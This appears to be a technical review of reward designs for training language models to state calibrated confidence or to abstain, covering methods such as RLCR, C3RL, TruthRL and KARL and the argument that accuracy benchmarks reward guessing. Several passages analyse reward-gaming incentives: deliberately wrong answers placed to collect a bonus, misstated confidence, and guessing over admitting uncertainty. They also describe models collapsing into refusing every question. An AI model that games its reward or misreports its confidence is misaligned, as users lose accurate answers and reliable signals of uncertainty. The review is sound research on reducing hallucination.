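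On HotpotQA questions with evidence removed, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues trace this to a habit of making the three confidences add up to 1. The correct answer was on the list only 27% of the time, so an honest total would have averaged 0.27. In principle the Brier term penalizes the excess, but training did not break the habit. (It can't have been universal. The ECE of the totals was 0.44, so if both figures come from the same questions, the average total was at most 0.71.)

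### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a second number: u, its confidence that its reasoning was sound. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

- 0.4(q − u)² if the answer is correct
- 0.15u² if the answer is wrong

The idea is that high confidence in an answer should require high confidence in the steps that led to it. But no term in the reward depends on whether the reasoning was sound. Both penalties depend only on the answer's correctness, so the best value of u depends only on p. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

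q = p / (1 + d), with d = 0.06p(1 − p) / (0.15 + 0.25p)

and u = q · 0.4p / (0.15 + 0.25p).

| True probability p | Best answer confidence q | Best reasoning confidence u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The full reward is therefore no longer proper. It favours understating confidence in the answer by up to about 0.03, which would help a model that remains somewhat overconfident after training.

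Lee and Lee compared the method with their own RLCR runs on Big-Math. Averaged over maths benchmarks, ECE was lower with the method than with RLCR, at 0.18 against 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 against 0.29 for a Llama model and 0.15 against 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. These averages depend heavily on competition exams with 30 or 40 problems each. On the two largest test sets, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was higher with the method than with RLCR, at 0.06 against 0.03 on Big-Math and 0.25 against 0.24 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

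Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's confidences at random among the questions, which keeps their overall distribution but removes any link to particular answers. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22. They take this increase as proof that the gain doesn't come only from spreading confidence out. They are right, but about three-quarters of the ECE gain over RLCR remained after the shuffle. The stronger evidence for the method is on Qwen3-8B, where AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

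### A bonus for the right side of one half

C3RL, the method in *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), replaces the Brier score with a bonus or penalty β. The model states its confidence from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as "certain". The model gains β if it is certain and correct or uncertain and wrong, and loses β otherwise.

If a model's answer is correct with probability p, stating a confidence of 6 or more gives an expected bonus of pβ − (1 − p)β = β(2p − 1), and stating 5 or less gives the negative of that. High confidence therefore gives the larger expected bonus exactly when p exceeds one half. The bonus can't elicit anything more precise, because stating 6 gives the same bonus as stating 10, whether the model is right 55% or 99% of the time.

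Could the model collect the bonus by being wrong on purpose? Let a correct answer earn c. A deliberately wrong answer with low confidence earns β for certain. An honest attempt with p below one half, also stated with low confidence, earns on average

cp + β(1 − 2p) = β + p(c − 2β)

This is more than β as long as β is below c/2, and the same limit is enough when p is above one half. For c = 1 the limit is 0.5. In their runs, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, which a well-formed wrong answer also receives, so the limit was 0.45. They used β = 0.1 and tried no value above 0.4, so deliberate errors never increased the expected reward.

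The third term in the reward depends on how the model did before training, when Yang and colleagues ran it ten times on each question. If all ten attempts failed, the term adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct answer. If all ten succeeded, it subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a wrong answer. On those questions, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers grows to 1.4 and the limit on β to 0.7. The term has no effect on the roughly two-thirds of training questions with mixed results. It never depends on the stated confidence, so it adds no incentive to report more about p than whether it is above or below one half.

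| In-domain results | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: AUROC | ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.514 | 0.285 | 0.587 | 0.463 |
| RLCR | 0.751 | 0.109 | 0.799 | 0.072 |
| C3RL without the third term | 0.700 | 0.119 | 0.697 | 0.136 |
| C3RL | 0.748 | 0.076 | 0.734 | 0.142 |

C3RL, which adds a third term to RLCR's reward, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than RLCR on the Qwen model, but RLCR was better on both measures on the Llama model.

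Yang and colleagues credit C3RL with finer-grained confidence because its values spread across the scale, while those of their RLCR model piled up at 1 and 10. The incentives should produce the opposite pattern, since the Brier score encourages intermediate values and C3RL's bonus neither encourages nor discourages them. C3RL's spread may be left over from before training. The original RLCR model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, did use the middle of the scale. If the re-run kept the division by the standard deviation that Damani and colleagues had removed, that could explain the pile-up.

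Even a coarse confidence signal can save computation. Yang and colleagues sample one response at a time, add up the confidence for each answer, and stop once the top answer is far enough ahead of the second. On in-domain questions, this method needed an average of 10.9 responses to match the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote, while an earlier stopping rule that only counts votes needed 13.7.

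## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence thresholds they imply

The C3RL bonus only separates answers that are more likely right than wrong from the rest. A penalty for wrong answers can set the threshold at any probability, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence, as long as the model may answer "I don't know".

### From penalty to threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. An answer that is correct with probability p then earns on average

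p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is positive, which means p > λ/(1 + λ). A confidence threshold of t therefore requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty λ | Average reward for answering at p = 0.8 | Rescaled rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | 0.1, 0, −0.9 |

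The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a model that followed the rule exactly would have an accuracy of at least t on the questions it answered. Its accuracy would usually be well above t. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.75 would give 87.5% accuracy at 25% coverage.

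The last column of the table multiplies all three rewards by 1 − t. Answering then earns p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average, which is still positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the best decision is the same. Adding t to each of these rewards gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The *Nature* version prefers this form because it is easy to explain. If a blank earns 75% credit, answering is the better choice when you are more than 75% sure.

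The scale of the rewards hardly matters in a training run with one fixed threshold, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes its effect entirely. Scale does matter when a run mixes thresholds without that division. At t = 0.99, the original penalty is 99, and He and colleagues warn that the questions with the highest thresholds can dominate the update. After rescaling, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

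### The argument about evaluations

Kalai and colleagues proposed these penalties for benchmarks. Their argument has four premises.

Pretraining leaves errors even when the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For example, no classifier can infer one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

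The proof assumes an unusual kind of calibration, in which the total probability the model gives to the texts it rates as likely matches how common those texts are in the data. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has stopped hallucinating to be "poorly calibrated" in this sense. The model's stated confidence is a different quantity and can still be calibrated.

The second premise is that binary grading, like the binary correctness reward, always favours a guess over a blank.

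Third, the benchmarks that developers care about use this grading. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

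The fourth premise is that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by these scores, so the incentive to guess affects the finished model. This premise has the least evidence. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, but any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer (a confidence threshold of 7.6%) ranks GPT-5-mini higher. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy scores, but it doesn't show that developers chose their methods by them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on this test.

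Kalai and colleagues conclude from these premises that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't help much, because the accuracy benchmarks will outweigh them. They want the main benchmarks to change instead. Their conclusion doesn't depend on all of the first premise, because a model that is unsure for any reason has the same incentive to guess.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Error penalties are an old idea, and some American and Indian entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the scoring be included in each question. If the penalty is hidden, no single model is best in general, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. If the question includes a confidence threshold t, one model can be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its probability of being correct exceeds t. An evaluator can check for this behaviour, which they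 call behavioural calibration, by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

The *Nature* version tests whether such scoring would favour a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Each cell below gives the score without this check, then the score with it.

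| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

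The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy. Under a penalty of 1 it raises every score, whether or not the question states the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to favour the check. The gains in the third column need a qualification, because when the question told the model never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a different method, a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

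The scores without the check are the better evidence for stating the scoring in the question. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher when the question mentioned the penalty, with Grok 4 rising from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more at higher thresholds, though not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

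### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate the problem. They reason that some questions have no findable answer, so accuracy will never reach 100%, and that binary grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

Some benchmarks already report calibration error alongside accuracy, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. For many uses it would be better to withhold those answers, especially from readers who ignore low-confidence warnings.

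The preprint concedes two other points. First, real users rarely state a threshold, so a benchmark that states one is less like ordinary use, and it can't test whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. Second, correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a useful reply may hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, and some errors are worse than others. The preprint argues that three categories are at least better than two.

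Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

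Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold t. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model with accurate beliefs could also score below zero if it never compared them with t, which complicates Kalai and colleagues' interpretation of the frontier models' negative scores as overconfidence.

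The four frontier models responded to the threshold, so the failure may be limited to smaller models. Stating thresholds in evaluations is still useful, since Moon needed them to find the failure. Because of the failure, though, a high abstention rate proves little until the evaluator has checked that the rate changes with t.

### What follows for training

Kalai et al. do not train a model in either version of their paper. They claim that benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers tune models towards the scores that benchmarks report. Other researchers have used 1, 0 and −λ directly as a training reward.

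The same threshold formula applies in training, but a policy-gradient update can make abstention more likely only if the model already abstains in some of its samples, whereas an exam-taker can work out from the rules when to leave a blank. A fixed penalty also trains a single threshold into the model. Training with λ = 3 produces a model suited to users who want answers only when the model is more than 75% confident, unless the prompt states the threshold and the model learns to follow it.

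### Averaging over thresholds

Having the model state its confidence can avoid the second difficulty. If the model gives an answer with confidence q, a user with any threshold t can accept the answer when q exceeds t and discard it otherwise. Wu and colleagues based a training reward on this idea in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), after a model trained with thresholds in its prompts had failed to respond to them. Their reward averages the threshold score over many values of t.

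Take the rescaled scores, 1 − t for an accepted correct answer, −t for an accepted wrong one and 0 for a discarded one, and let t be uniform between 0 and 1. Only thresholds below q count, so the averages are

correct: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

wrong: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

Doubling them gives 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. These are the two values of the RLCR reward a − (q − a)². Training on correctness minus the Brier score is therefore the same as grading every answer at all thresholds at once. At q = 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36.

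The derivation also shows why honest reporting maximizes the expected score. At each threshold t below q, the answer earns p − t on average. Stating a confidence above p adds thresholds where this average is negative, and stating one below p gives up thresholds where it is positive. A deliberate error never helps, because a correct answer scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one at every threshold below q.

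### Other weightings of the threshold

Thresholds needn't count equally. With a weight w(t) on each, the rewards are

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t)(1 − t) dt for a correct answer, and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) t dt for a wrong one

Differentiating them gives f′ = w(q)(1 − q) and g′ = −w(q)q, the general condition for a proper rule. The weight that sets where on the scale a misreport costs most is thus also the weight on users with that threshold. (The connection is older than language models. Moon traces it to work by the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989.)

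Wu and colleagues note that the rule is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. If a range of thresholds has none, moving q within that range does not change the score. The C3RL bonus puts all its weight at one half, so confidences of 6 and 10 earn the same bonus. Wu and colleagues also consider a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0, where the model should attempt everything as in an ordinary exam, and thresholds near 1, where it should answer only when almost certain.

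Tan and colleagues prove a converse. Suppose a reward makes honesty optimal, never falls with confidence for correct answers or rises with it for wrong ones, and is never lower on average when p is higher. Then it must be a weighted threshold score plus two constants, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, with the first at least as large as the second. The Brier score alone does not meet this condition, because at zero confidence a correct answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR adds a correctness reward of 1, which makes these two scores equal. If the Brier term had twice its weight, the correct answer would again score less than the wrong one. An honest attempt with p = 0.25 would then score −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

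Averaging the original scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) uniformly over t is an example of a different weighting. A correct answer then earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

| Stated confidence | RLCR: correct | RLCR: wrong | Hybrid: correct | Hybrid: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
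| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

Rescaling the scores makes no difference at a single threshold, but it changes the average over thresholds. In terms of the rescaled scores, the hybrid has weight 1/(1 − t), which puts most of the emphasis on users with high confidence thresholds. If p is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, while under RLCR either error lowers the reward by 0.04. A model that can't estimate p precisely therefore does better under the hybrid by erring on the low side. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that favor erring on the high side, and in their experiments the trained models tended to be over- or underconfident in the direction expected from the weighting.

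## Training models to abstain with ternary rewards

Several groups have trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, so that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Some of the models abstained mostly on questions they would have answered wrongly, while others stopped answering altogether.

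### How TruthRL separates abstentions from errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to 1, which puts the threshold at one half. The method, first released in September 2025, trains with GRPO. The model is prompted to reason, put its final answer in a box, and write "I don't know" there if it is uncertain. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compares the response with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The paper doesn't give the rule that separates abstentions from wrong answers, but because the phrase is fixed, it is probably a simple text match.

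Wei and colleagues compare the ternary reward with a binary reward that assigns −1 instead of 0 to anything that isn't correct, but still gives wrong answers and abstentions the same advantage. Under the ternary reward, a group of two responses, one wrong and one "I don't know", gets rewards of −1 and 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

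Correct answers in the group raise the mean and can turn the abstention's advantage negative. With C correct and W wrong responses in a group of G, the mean reward is (C − λW)/G. An abstention earns 0, so training reinforces it when λW > C, which is the same as

C / (C + W) < λ / (1 + λ)

The left side is the success rate of the attempts in the group. GRPO therefore applies the threshold to the model's observed success on each question, provided that at least one sampled response abstains. (Wei and colleagues class every group with a correct answer as one that discourages abstention. At λ = 1 that holds only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.)

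### Results on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They also tested on HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. Their truthfulness score is a weighted sum of the shares of correct, abstaining and wrong responses. With the default weights of 1, 0 and −1, the score is accuracy minus the hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly). The score then equals the average training reward, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

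| Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved text | Correct on CRAG | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness | Truthfulness, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 | −8.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 25.6 |

R-Tuning uses ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL lowered accuracy on CRAG by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points. When the model had to answer from memory, its abstention rate on CRAG rose to 45%, which is appropriate because it had less information.

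On comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the error rate fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the eliminated errors became correct answers rather than abstentions.

On MuSiQue, TruthRL's Llama and Qwen models both scored slightly below zero, with and without retrieved text, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A model that answered only when it had at least a one-half chance of being correct could not score below zero on average. The gains on CRAG also shrink as models get larger, from 31.9 points of truthfulness for the 8-billion-parameter model to 10.9 for a 32-billion Qwen model and 8.5 for a 70-billion Llama model, which made fewer errors to begin with.

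### Other rewards for abstaining

If abstaining earns r instead of 0, answering is better when its expected reward, 2p − 1, exceeds r, so the threshold moves to (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG. In the last column of this table, each abstention counts for half a point.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness | With half credit |
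|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 gives the best balance. But their score also counts an abstention as 0, so it measures exactly what that reward trains. Anyone who gives half credit for an abstention should prefer the model trained with a reward of 0.5.

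More elaborate rewards did not improve on the ternary reward. One variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Adding this to the binary reward raised average truthfulness from 4.5 to 11.7, but adding it to the ternary reward lowered the average from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which go out of date as the model improves. They also tried rewarding good reasoning, and truthfulness on CRAG stayed the same or fell by up to 1.6 points. Their judge scores reasoning by whether it supplies what is needed to answer, and reasoning that ended in an abstention scored 0%, so rewarding reasoning this way discourages honest abstention.

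### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call the same reward Reinforced Hesitation and train one model per value of λ. In their first test, they train Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which each of five to seven people either always lies or always tells the truth.

With λ = 0 the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1 it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. With λ = 10 it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, including more than 95% of the hard ones, and got less than 1% wrong. With λ = 20 it abstained on everything.

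They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns below are the average scores the models would earn at two penalties.

| Training penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
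| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The first step is cheap, with one point of correct answers lost for five points of errors. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 costs about seven correct answers for every error avoided, so it makes sense only where an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. (Mohamadi and colleagues chose their checkpoints on the same problems, so all the scores may be slightly flattering.)

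They also compared these models with one trained in the style of RLCR, which can apply any confidence threshold by withholding answers that fall below it. The two approaches tied when the penalty for errors was zero. The separate models did better at every other penalty, especially the high ones, but they require one training run per penalty.

The models can also be used in a cascade, where the most cautious model tries first and, whenever a model abstains, a less cautious one tries next. On MATH the cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 samples from the λ = 0 model. But the final model answers nearly everything, so the error rate returned to 10%.

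Asking again can also turn abstentions into answers. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model went from 77.5% to 92.5% correct when it could retry up to 64 times, while its errors rose from 3% to 7%. It got roughly four in five of the puzzles it had first declined and later answered right, far above the threshold of one half. The model may have been too cautious, or "I don't know" may often have meant that one chain of reasoning had failed and a new attempt went better.

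### Abstention collapse

The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle, although answering some of them could have earned a higher reward. When scored with a penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model still earned 0.56 per puzzle, while a model that never answers earns 0. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can lead to universal abstention.

If a model gives eight responses to one question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know", each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each abstention gets 0. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Two correct answers and six wrong ones would get the same advantages under the binary reward. A milder penalty would not change the advantages. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation would all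 shrink tenfold.

Groups with only wrong and abstaining responses are common early in training. When Gao and colleagues sampled two models on factual questions, these made up most of the groups that could change the abstention rate. Each one makes "I don't know" more likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for every question, the effect spreads to questions it could have answered. Once all eight responses to every question are abstentions, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Llama-3.1-8B quickly reached 100% abstention on Natural Questions when trained with 64 questions per batch, the smallest of three batch sizes.

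A model that abstains too often can recover while it still answers some questions. In the λ = 10 run of Mohamadi and colleagues, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. Wei and colleagues also did not report a collapse with the same reward, the same Llama model and a batch of 64. Their model could reason before answering, whereas Gao and colleagues trained on short answers without reasoning.

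Some apparent collapses may be a sensible response to the reward. If a model can't tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, its best policy is to answer everything when its average accuracy is above the threshold and nothing when it is below. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this with two small models and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B got 47% right and Qwen3-4B got 68%.

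| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-2B abstained | Qwen-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The Granite model switched from answering almost everything to answering almost nothing as the threshold passed its average accuracy. The Qwen model changed gradually and kept its better answers, with 82% accuracy on the questions it still attempted at the highest reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

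Jha and colleagues also ran into the opposite failure on open-ended maths problems, where Granite never abstained after training. It had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses beforehand, so reinforcement learning had very few abstentions to reinforce. They then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" before running reinforcement learning again. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained. The larger Qwen model of Mohamadi and colleagues did learn to abstain on maths, so the subject itself isn't the obstacle.

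### KARL's adaptive reward

Gao and colleagues base the reward for abstaining on the group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, they treat the question as within the model's knowledge, and an abstention receives −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, an abstention receives +1. Unlike labels fixed in advance, this estimate of the model's knowledge changes as the model learns.

| Group of eight | Reward | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
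|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | Ternary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | KARL | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong | Ternary | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 correct, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong | KARL | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The adaptive reward changes only groups that contain all three kinds of response, so it leaves the troublesome groups unchanged. The defence against collapse is instead a first stage of training in which a random half of the questions use the binary reward, which gives no credit to abstentions in any group. The other half use the adaptive reward so that the model keeps its ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

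| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Adaptive reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The adaptive reward alone did little better than the fixed ternary one, so most of the benefit comes from the mixed first stage. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, and the final abstention rate was zero.

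KARL also answers at a lower threshold. Suppose a model always attempts a question and is right with probability p. An abstention in a group of eight would earn +1 only if the other seven attempts all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷. Before GRPO's rescaling, answering is then better on average when p exceeds (1 − p)⁷, or about 0.20, compared with 0.50 under the ternary reward. With groups of four the figure is 0.32, and abstention did rise to 57% when Gao and colleagues used groups of four. (Groups of sixteen should have lowered it but left it at 42%.)

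KARL's advantage over the ternary reward depends partly on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + U·T, where T, U and F are the shares of correct, abstaining and wrong responses. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that always answers scores its accuracy. On Natural Questions, KARL scored 66.8 and the ternary reward 59.8. TruthRL's score narrows KARL's lead to 26.0 against 23.4, and the ternary model scores higher if the penalty for wrong answers is raised above 1.5. KARL still wins by TruthRL's score in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets, which a greater willingness to answer would not explain by itself. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, where the ternary model abstained 83% of the time.

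### Paying an abstention as much as a correct answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. A verifier model compares the whole response with web documents collected beforehand and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the highest reward. An answer with probability p of passing the check earns p on average, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer.

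Chen and colleagues rely on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones. On its own, this penalty is weak. If the starting model abstains on a question 1% of the time, the penalty for always abstaining on it is β · ln 100, which is 0.005 for the β = 0.001 of their main run. At the optimum of this objective, the model would abstain unless it was more than 99.5% sure.

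After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 28% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was right on only 40% of the PopQA questions it answered, up from 22%.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct before → after | Wrong before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% |

Something other than the optimum must therefore be keeping the model from abstaining more. Within a group, correct answers and abstentions get the same advantage, so training never directly replaces one with the other. Training makes abstention more likely only where the model also produces errors. Chen and colleagues also stopped training once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, so a model trained for longer might well abstain more.

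Their ablation supports a role for the drift penalty. With β = 0.001 the model drifted into short, uninformative replies that contained few errors, and its win rate in open-ended chat fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 all the same, and the 4-billion one used 0.003.)

For longer text, the method trains the model to leave out doubtful claims rather than refuse to answer. In short biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

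### Unanswerable questions, partial answers and hedges

All these rewards depend on a grader that sorts responses into a few classes, and some responses don't fit. A question with a false premise has no ordinary answer, but "I don't know" isn't the best reply either. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both prompt the model to write "invalid question" instead. This earns +1 if the reference answer is also "invalid question", while "I don't know" earns 0. If a question's answer can't be found at all, every attempt fails, so the reward pushes the model towards abstaining. Training needs enough questions of this sort. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

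TruthRL's judge accepts a list only if it contains exactly the items in the reference, so naming two of three items gets the same penalty as inventing all three. A model that is 75% sure of each item, independently, has a 42% chance of getting all three right, so saying "I don't know" has a higher expected reward. Binary RAR, by contrast, gives two correct items full marks because its verifier doesn't count omissions as errors. The verifier also accepts claims that the documents neither support nor contradict, so some invented claims go unpenalized.

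Strict grading can cause a model to abstain on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a rule-based checker, the model got 3.6% of CRAG wrong and its truthfulness was −3.6, so it got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96%. A checker that rejects correct answers for their wording lowers the apparent success rate of attempts, and when that rate falls below one half, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering.

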